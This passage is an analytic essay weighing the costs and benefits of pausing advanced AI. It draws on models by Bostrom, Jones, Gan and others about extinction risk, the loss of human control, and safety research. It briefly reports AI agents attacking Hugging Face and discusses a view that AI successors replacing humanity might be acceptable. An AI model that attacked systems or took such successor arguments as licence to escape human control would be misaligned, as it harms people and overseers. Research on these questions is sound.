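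Jones has no data on how effective the spending would be, and they would be hard to collect because nobody can observe how the chance of extinction changes after a research grant. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him admitting that he can't say exactly what the right number is. Jones's result is good evidence that a society that believes in a 1 percent danger should look hard for ways to spend money on reducing it, but much weaker evidence that there are useful ways to spend 8 percent of GDP.

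### Probabilities nobody can check

Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from below 0.01 percent (LeCun) to above 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). A group of accurate forecasters put it at 0.38 percent, Musk, Altman and Amodei have mentioned figures between about 10 and 25 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it at about 50 percent. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, but no one can collect points after an extinction, so the forecasts may be too optimistic.

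Jones relies more on a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned over 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and the averages were above 10 percent. The large sample makes these estimates better evidence than the opinions of a few famous people. But skill at building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilization, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

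The disagreement matters less for a short pause than for a permanent ban. The table uses the worked example to show what share of the danger a one-year delay would have to remove, depending on how large people believe the danger is.

| Chance of extinction without a delay | Share to remove, logarithmic | Share to remove, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | more than all of it | about 70% |
| 5% | about 15% | about 3% |
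| 10% | about 6% | none |

The last entry is zero because, with a curvature of 2, a 10 percent risk is so far above the break-even level that postponing it is worthwhile even if people learn nothing from the delay. Not building the AI at all would be better still. Someone who agrees with the accurate forecasters should reject a one-year pause unless it would be remarkably effective, while for someone who agrees with the surveyed researchers, a modest reduction in risk would be enough to justify it. People also disagree about whether a delay would lower the risk by even that much.

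### Curvature and discounting

Most of the curvature estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite are above 1, which favors caution. Economists infer them from ordinary choices, such as how much people work or save. No one has had to choose between their present life and a gamble that might make them a thousand times richer, so applying the estimates to that choice requires extrapolating far beyond the evidence behind them.

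Both utility functions in the worked example have absurd consequences in extreme cases. With logarithmic utility, people should accept a 99 percent chance of extinction for a 1 percent chance of infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and says it is part of why economists often prefer a higher curvature. But with a curvature of 2, a year of life has negative value for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. The function may describe Americans fairly well, but it can't be right for the whole world, which would also bear the risk.

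Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of about 11 percent in the worked example, twice what the average American should accept. But the people who will decide are mostly richer than average. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies and governments have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, or feel forced by their rivals to take the risk. If so, they will take risks most people would refuse.

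These models discount people's future wellbeing as well as their money, which Ord rejects. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, a good life a century from now counts for about 5 percent of one today. The table shows the results of the worked example at other rates.

| Discount rate | Break-even risk, logarithmic | Break-even risk, curvature 2 | Reduction a one-year delay must achieve, logarithmic | Reduction a one-year delay must achieve, curvature 2 |
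|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.50 points | 0.10 points |
| 3% | 29% | 5.5% | 0.84 points | 0.27 points |
| 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 0.98 points | 0.39 points |

Patient people should accept more existential risk if utility is logarithmic, because the gains from faster growth keep accumulating, but less if utility has a curvature of 2, because ordinary growth would eventually make them almost as well off. In both cases, a lower discount rate makes a one-year delay easier to justify, because patient people lose little by waiting a year and have a longer future to protect.

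Longer lives can change this pattern. Jones finds that people should accept a risk of over 90 percent, even with a curvature of 3, if the discount rate is very low and the death rate is halved. The weight of the future then declines by 0.05 percent a year with AI, compared with 0.55 percent without it, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. Part of the effect comes from permanently faster population growth, because births continue as before while fewer people die. In another case, with a fixed number of births, a doubled lifespan and no discounting, people should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. These results depend heavily on how much the lives of people not yet born should count.

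### Pausing or paying

People who want to reduce the danger from AI could slow its development or pay for safety work without slowing it. To compare the costs, we can calculate the share of consumption people would have to give up for ten years to be as badly off as they would be after a one-year delay. If AI would bring 10 percent growth, that share is 26 percent with logarithmic utility and 10 percent with a utility curvature of 2. If AI would bring 4.5 percent growth, the shares are 9 percent and 4 percent.

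At the lower growth rate, a one-year pause therefore costs at most about the 8.1 percent of GDP that Jones would spend, on average, to reduce the risk. Anyone who accepts his result can't easily reject the pause as too expensive. They would have to argue that spending the money directly would reduce the risk more than the pause would.

One country can fund safety research without waiting for its rivals to agree and without delaying new medicines. But 8.1 percent of American GDP is about $2.5 trillion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on making AI's goals compatible with human ones in 2022. There are certainly more now, but even a hundred times as many could not spend trillions of dollars well, because new researchers need years of training and some experiments take the same time regardless of funding.

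Researchers' time may therefore be scarcer than their funding, which is an argument for slowing down. A government could also slow development and increase research funding together. The extra funding would probably achieve more during a pause, because researchers could finish studying one generation of models before companies replaced it with the next.

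## Whose lives count, and how long to wait

The economic models in the previous section mainly count the interests of people alive today and discount the future. A person-affecting view considers only people who exist now or will exist in any case. An impartial view gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written a paper from each point of view, 23 years apart, and the two give opposite impressions of how long people should be willing to wait for advanced AI.

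### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The number is far larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom assumes that one star could power 10^42 computing operations a second and that a mind needs 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds, and each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives.

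Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor speed overwhelmingly. Stars last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of what people could do with them, while extinction wastes all of it. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.27 to 0.84 points in the previous section's worked example. The number of people per star doesn't affect Bostrom's conclusion, because it multiplies the losses from both delay and extinction.

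The argument fails if later lives count for less. Bostrom says it can allow for some discounting, but at a steady 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of one today. The argument also leaves out dangers that continue during a delay. If war and engineered diseases have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and advanced AI would remove that danger, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) weighs these background dangers against the one-time risk of launching advanced AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

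Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody alive today will live to see other stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if new technology might let people now alive live for centuries, they have a strong reason to want it before they die. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

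### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how to balance the risk of building superintelligence against the lives lost by waiting. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make, because everyone alive will die anyway, about 170,000 of them each day.

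He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence could reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

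Waiting is also an option, and safety research might lower the risk in the meantime. If S is the share of today's people still alive at the launch and P is the chance that the launch kills everyone, the average person can expect this many more years:

40 × (1 − S) + 1,400 × S × (1 − P)

In the model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent now and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, to 18 percent after one year. Launching immediately gives people an average of 1,120 years of life. Waiting one year gives them 1,121, because the lower risk almost exactly offsets the deaths during that year, and waiting five years gives them 1,094. The average is highest if the launch comes after eight months. The table shows Bostrom's results for other cases.

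| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is extremely slow, waiting achieves little.

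When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, people should launch immediately, since waiting means more years of the worse life. The wait rises again to 1.1 years when Bostrom also assumes that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. He sets the curvature, which determines how quickly extra years lose value, at 0.26, a figure from research on how people value length of life. At that value, a person should accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of the life ahead of them. Most people would probably refuse, and a higher curvature would lengthen the waits.

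The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5 percent a year means about 200 million deaths annually, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. He gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people die old. With realistic death rates, the best wait in the same case rises from eight months to about ten years. More than 600 million people would die in those ten years, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 20 to 7 percent, which would save about a billion lives on average. The correction matters less if people are impatient for a better life. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, it lengthens the wait from nothing to a little over two years.

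The short waits also depend on the assumption that AI would nearly abolish death. Even an infinite lifespan would hardly change the results, though several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary. But if AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait in the original example would be almost 11 years instead of eight months.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

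Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after companies have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, but before they put it into wide use. Safety researchers can then test the system directly and use it to help with their research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing what the final one will be like. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

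In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away. Safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until AGI arrives, at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the three and a half months after that, by 25 percent over the following year, and more slowly from then on. If the risk is 20 percent today, it falls to about 12 percent by the time AGI arrives. The best pause in Bostrom's model is then three and a half months, which lowers the risk to about 8 percent. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch about four years sooner, at a risk of about 10 percent.

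In Bostrom's model, a halt to frontier development now would therefore come at the wrong time. Amodei similarly argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, although he thinks today's models are already worth studying. But Bostrom assumes the burst of progress and has no data on how fast researchers would make a finished AGI safer. His late pause is also more like delaying a release than pausing frontier development, because the dangerous system already exists and its owner has agreed not to use it widely.

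A fixed delay is also less useful than one that responds to evidence. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system's chance of failing each test equals its actual risk, so a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails 80 percent of the time. Before testing, people in this model have no idea how dangerous the system is. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would wait after a failed test.

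Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead on extra precautions. This pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, and it requires no new government powers. But he notes that the lead is currently only a few months.

### Harms of a pause that fails

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work could move underground or to less careful countries, a military exemption could shift it toward weapons, and parties to a treaty could cheat. A pause could also cause a recession, lead to totalitarian enforcement, or never end.

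In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called most of this list "strawmen". The reader argued that the risks of bad regulation, secret development, military exemptions and cheating show only that governments might fail to achieve a pause, not that a real one would be harmful or that racing ahead would be safer.

This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the list to show that a successful pause would be bad. But a government can't guarantee that a pause will succeed. If attempting one has a one in three chance of driving research into secret military laboratories, that risk counts against the attempt. The same standard applies to racing ahead, which can also go wrong.

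The same reader was less convincing about recession, dismissing the concern because the economy did well before AI. But AI investment accounted for about a third of American growth in 2026, so a sudden stop could cause a recession. The reader also expected a pause to last until there was a global consensus on lifting it. That condition makes Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban more plausible, since one large country could block the consensus for decades.

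### What people want besides a longer life

Other readers objected to counting only the welfare of the living. Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. He expected people to use the paper as a vague argument for acceleration despite its caveats.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the person-affecting stance to that of a sociopath who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it deserves some weight, and that it is useful to work out the implications of one view at a time. Habryka was not satisfied, because Bostrom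 often states conclusions in the paper without noting that they depend on the person-affecting view, as when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy".

Habryka seems right about the wording, but it is harder to say whether he is right about what people value. He argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive lived happy lives. Another reader answered that people have fewer and fewer children and spend little on preventing extinction, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. People may well care about future generations, but not enough to give up a cure for their mother's Alzheimer's disease.

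Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the optimal wait, though. One reader reran Bostrom's simplest model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. With a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and people would still expect to live another 1,008 years on average.

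The same reader noticed that the model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone like the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet for anyone who cares about the future, that would be less bad than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that 97 percent is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, not the level that is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people at random may be worse than allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it relies on moral considerations that his model does not include.

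The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader thought survival could be worse, for example if AI obeyed a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Another doubted that everyone would get the life extension. If only billionaires received it, average life expectancy would hardly change, and the case for taking the risk would disappear for nearly everyone else.

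### If artificial successors count

Barnett's third position, from his 2026 essay on AI risks, is that artificial minds matter too, so human extinction would not end everything of value. He compares people today to a tribe of hunter-gatherers who see the arrival of farming as the end of the world. Farming did destroy entire cultures, often violently, but the human species went on. Barnett expects most future relationships, discoveries and joys to occur among digital people, and thinks it will one day seem arbitrary to exclude them. He thinks it would be a terrible tragedy if AI killed everyone, but he considers this unlikely and expects humans and AI to live together peacefully.

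One reader objected that people took up farming to feed their own children, and would probably have refused if they had foreseen that it would lead to their replacement. Barnett granted that they knew less about the trade than people do now, but thought it a good one in hindsight. Another reader said that most hunter-gatherers never made the trade, because farmers outnumbered them and drove them out. Barnett answered that most people today aren't developing AI either. His answer keeps the comparison accurate but also strengthens the objection, because it means a few people would be imposing the risk on everyone else.

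A third reader argued that killing everyone would show that an AI was not a worthy successor, even if it enjoyed turning the world into paperclips. Even if some artificial minds could matter, Barnett's argument holds only if the particular systems that survived a catastrophe had good experiences, and nobody knows whether they would. By contrast, there was little doubt that the farmers who replaced hunter-gatherers could love their children or enjoy a meal, because they were also human.

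Anyone who cares about digital people can also support a delay, because such people could live just as well if AI arrived ten years later. The 10^29 lives a second in Bostrom's estimate are minds running on computers, and he still concluded that safety should come first. On Barnett's view, failure would be less bad, since something of value might survive it. How much less bad depends on how good the successors' lives would be compared with those of the people, human or digital, who would otherwise have lived.

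### The old, the young and the unborn

In Bostrom's model, old, sick, poor or unhappy people should want AI sooner than healthy, comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait. The table applies his simplest formula to people with different life expectancies, again assuming that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Years left to live without AI | Highest risk at which to launch now | Best wait if the risk is 20% today |
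|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | none |
| 10 | 48% | none |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months |
| 70 | 11% | 5.4 years |

The conflict between young and old is sharper than in the formula, which gives each person the same chance of dying every year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects AI to bring. Her chance of dying over the next ten years is less than 1 percent, while a ten-year delay would lower the launch risk from 20 to 7 percent. She gains almost nothing from haste except some extra years of a better life. Most 85-year-olds, however, would die during the delay.

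Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he thinks they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. He rejects the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, which would favor the young and a longer wait. He argues that old people mostly suffer from poor health, which AI might cure, and that many of them value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

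These are good reasons to take old people's interests seriously, but they do not settle who may consent to the risk. A heart patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life. If an 85-year-old could choose a launch with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, they would also be risking the lives of their grandchildren, who could get the same benefits later at much lower risk. If the young chose to wait, they would be withholding a rescue from the old, but they would not have created the danger. People who think killing is worse than letting die will therefore side with the young more often than someone who follows Bostrom's arithmetic.

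Future generations can't take part in the decision. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, they lose nothing if humanity dies out, because they would never exist to suffer the loss, but on an impartial view they bear nearly all of the loss from extinction.

People don't always want what is in their interest according to the model. Bostrom notes that many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but also that the young love their parents, and he thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he may die in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65. He finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

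Governments could make waiting less harmful to old people by investing in medicine that does not require superintelligence. Some readers thought Bostrom had neglected this option and cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that research on aging has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

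### The same risk under each view

The table compares the positions under the same assumptions about danger. For every position, safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year and nobody discounts the future. For the impartial views, other threats also have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year until AI arrives. Successors are AI systems that outlive humanity after a catastrophe, and the table compares the value of their future with the value of the future people would otherwise have had.

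| Whose lives count | Wait at 5% risk | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | none | 8 months | 9 years |
| People now alive, with realistic death rates | none | 10 years | 17 years |
| Everyone, if successors are worth nothing | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
| Everyone, if successors are worth half as much | 9 years | 22 years | 31 years |
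| Everyone, if successors are worth 90% as much | none | 7 years | 16 years |
| Everyone, if successors are worth just as much | none | none | none |

At a 5 percent risk, people who care only about the living would launch immediately, while those who care about all future people would wait 16 years. At 50 percent, every view except the last supports waiting at least nine years. The moral disagreement therefore matters most to people who think the danger is fairly small.

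Counting successors justifies an immediate launch at every level of risk only if their future would be about as good as humanity's. Even if it were 90 percent as good, a 20 percent risk would mean people should wait seven years. Barnett does not go as far as the view in the last row, because he also counts the deaths of people now alive as a grave loss. He supports speed both because of his moral view and because he believes the risk is small.

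The impartial wait at a 20 percent risk would fall from 29 years to 8 if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The impartial waits assume that safety research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades. If that progress stopped after ten years, there would be no reason to postpone a launch any further, and people would have to choose between accepting the remaining risk and giving up superintelligence for good.

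## Whether delay lowers the risk, and at what price

Most of the waiting times in the previous section depend on the assumption that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If researchers learned nothing during a pause, people would bear the cost of the pause and then face the same danger later. Several economists have modeled when delay lowers the total risk, and one has estimated what delay would cost AI companies' customers.

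### When slowing down adds danger

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology, such as the chance of nuclear war each year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to fire. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance, such as training a model whose abilities nobody knows yet. Slower progress increases state hazard, because people spend more years at each dangerous level. It doesn't change step hazard if people take the same steps later and each is just as dangerous.

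Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use this distinction in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that stagnation is unsafe if a dangerous technology already exists, because people remain exposed to it indefinitely. Faster progress can reduce the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. If growth is already below that rate, slowing it further makes people poorer and less safe.

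They call the effect of wealth a Kuznets curve, after the economist who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Existential risk would follow a similar path, rising while people care more about consumption and falling once they can afford a lot of safety. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains why faster growth might then help. It makes each year more dangerous at first, but people live through fewer dangerous years before they are rich enough to prioritize safety.

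The case for speed is weaker if rushing makes each step more dangerous, for example because a laboratory has less time to test each model. Faster growth can then increase the danger from the steps, according to a passage that appears to come from the latest version of the paper and is quoted on a business blog (2PM, *Strategy*, 2026). The safest growth rate may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

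Suppose a laboratory working at full speed would reach the next level of capability in a year. Its current model poses a 2 percent danger during that year, and the advance itself poses an 8 percent danger. Suppose also that going half as fast makes the advance half as dangerous. If v is the laboratory's speed and full speed is 1, the total danger is roughly:

danger in percent = 2/v + 8v

The total risk is 10 percent at full speed, 8 percent at half speed, 10 percent again at a quarter of full speed, and about 21 percent at a tenth. If the current model instead posed an 8 percent risk at full speed and the advance posed 2 percent, any slowdown would increase the total.

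Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result counts more against a slowdown of all technology than against a pause in AI. In an earlier version (2024), they specified that they meant acceleration across all sectors alike. During an AI pause, researchers could still develop vaccines and work on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allowed for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when speed itself adds danger. People who want to pace AI believe both conditions hold, since competition keeps companies from slowing down alone and testing can't keep up with development.

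The Kuznets curve is also disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier model by Aschenbrenner for assuming that consumption drives the risk, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, he argues that without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect the risk to fall. Another forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the argument for speed probably fails if the danger peaks high enough, as it might with AGI, because people may not survive long enough to benefit. The post adds that society can spend a larger share of its resources on safety without changing how fast it grows.

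### Learning before it is too late to turn back

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology that could cause a disaster. Because people learn about the danger over time, and sectors that adopt the technology may be unable to switch back, the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and more sectors can start using it.

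Suppose AI would save a country's hospitals $3 billion a year but has a one in five chance of containing a hidden flaw, which would come to light within a year. If hospitals could not switch back and the flaw would eventually cost $40 billion, they would give up $3 billion by waiting a year but avoid an expected loss of $8 billion. If they could switch back quickly and lose only $5 billion, the expected loss would be $1 billion, less than the $3 billion saved, so they should adopt the AI now.

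Waiting also makes little sense if people can discover the flaw only by using the technology. Delaying it in every hospital for a year would then teach nobody anything, so a trial in a few hospitals would be better.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology would then also do more harm. In the earlier calculations, faster growth only made delay more expensive. If AI's potential harm grows with its productivity, people who expect AI to become more capable may have more reason to wait.

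In this model, firms adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the harm they cause. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, an article on an earlier draft, reports that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors might work best. This is an argument for slowing diffusion where mistakes would be hard to reverse. It is a much weaker argument for pausing frontier development, which would hold back better models for accounting as well as for power stations.

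Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a company that learns both by waiting and by scaling up a technology, which it cannot later scale back. The company may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly. They show that regulators get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting this speed limit as they learn more. Regulators can do this without knowing what the company knows. Since the company tends to be too eager, it will go slower than the limit only if it has good reason to be careful, and society benefits from that caution too.

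Of the policies with the best guarantee, a speed limit of this kind is also the only one that regulators would never later have reason to abandon. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is fairly close to such a limit, provided officials change its length as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also called the 2023 open letter premature, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful AI without it causing significant harm.

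### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

To choose a speed limit, regulators need to know how much safety extra time would add. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works this out for a laboratory that has to meet two limits. The risk of irreversibly losing human control over AI must not exceed a set level in any month, and each level of capability must arrive no more than a year late, because a rival could overtake the laboratory.

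Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental tasks. At full speed, the laboratory in the model uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research, which improves its AI, and 5 percent for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research, which also gets faster as the AI improves.

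Safety research produces knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the amount of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger. Adding computing power to safety research has diminishing returns, so if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, 20 times the usual amount, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

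Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The example assumes that development at full speed would last 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted, although the current lead is four to eight months. It also judges that government limits based on outside risk assessments could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause. He infers that a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, a figure he calls the fitted productivity.

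Gan sets the monthly limit on risk at 4.9 percent for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent per company as an example. Without any safety knowledge, the last model in Gan's scenario would pose about 57 times the permitted risk, even if the laboratory had stopped advancing. Researchers would have to halve that risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if they have all the computing power, so they would need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in all, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted figure, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

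### Stopping for seven and a half months

The laboratory can meet both limits by pausing development at the start, putting all its computing power into safety research, and then following its original schedule from where it paused. After a year's pause, it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original research with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50. It can use the rest to serve customers and do more safety research.

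At the fitted productivity, Gan's cheapest policy of this kind stops development for 7.5 months. The laboratory then devotes 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to serving customers until the strongest model is ready. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of the services they would have had over five years, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. The table compares this policy with two that stop development for a year.

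| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it meets both limits | Service value lost over five years | Service value lost over two years | Risk at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | does not meet them | none | none | 75% |
| 7.5-month stop, then more for safety | 100% of fitted | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
| 12-month stop, then the usual share for safety | 108% | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| 12-month stop, then all spare computing power for safety | 69% | 13% | all | 2% |

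The last policy protects against safety research being less productive than expected. If the research is only 69 percent as productive as the fitted figure, the policy still meets both limits and leaves an 8 percent risk. The extra protection raises the five-year cost from 4.1 to 13 percent, and customers get nothing from the laboratory for 30 months. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work if productivity were between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted figure.

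Even the cheapest policy is much harsher on customers than the pauses described earlier, because the laboratory stops serving them for 7.5 months. Its cost looks small over five years because Gan assumes that AI services rapidly become more valuable. At full speed, customers would receive almost 14 times as much value over five years as over the first two. Losing about half of the first two years' value therefore reduces the five-year total by only 3.8 percent. If development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18, the cheapest policy costs 6.1 percent over five years, and the one that guards against weaker research costs 43 percent.

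### What the service figures leave out

Gan's figures measure the value of AI services to customers, not GDP. If those services were worth 5 percent of GDP over the five years, losing 4.1 percent of that value would cost about 0.2 percent of GDP. But the services could become a far larger part of the economy once AI can do nearly all mental work, and a delay would also hold back research and investment that depend on them. The figures leave out lost medical progress too, unless the price customers would pay for AI reflects it.

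The figures also don't account for whether customers survive to use the services. On Gan's assumptions about danger, people would have a 25 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe at full speed and a 92 percent chance with the 7.5-month stop. If they avoided it after the stop, they would receive 95.9 percent of the original service value. If services are worth nothing after a catastrophe, the stop raises their expected value from about 25 to 88 percent of what a safe laboratory could provide at full speed.

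Most people think the danger is smaller. Gan repeated the analysis with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The 57 and 69 percent thresholds didn't change, because he lowered the monthly limit along with the risk and assumed that a pause would remove the same share of it. On those assumptions, the 7.5-month stop would still reduce five-year service value by 4.1 percent, but it would lower a 5 percent risk to about 0.3 percent. Even if people cared only about the services they expect to receive over five years, the stop would be worthwhile when the full-speed risk is above roughly 4 percent.

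If regulators kept the original monthly limit instead, a laboratory with a 5 percent full-speed risk could meet it without stopping. Its monthly risk would peak at about 4.4 percent, just under the 4.9 percent limit. The reruns therefore show that the productivity thresholds don't depend on the 75 percent figure, but not that everyone should want the same pause.

Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and, in the main case, that the danger ends once the strongest model is ready. Gan also represents rivals only by the one-year deadline, but a rival might speed up when the leader stops. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model such a race and find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but can either raise or lower the risk. Limits on computing power could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on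 how companies respond.

### If safety research achieves nothing

A government could instead set how much computing power a laboratory uses for each activity. This would make the laboratory's schedule predictable, but the risk would depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. The table shows how several such rules would change the 75 percent risk. Every rule except the last would delay development by about a year.

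| Rule | Change in risk at fitted productivity | Change if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 points | +5.4 points |
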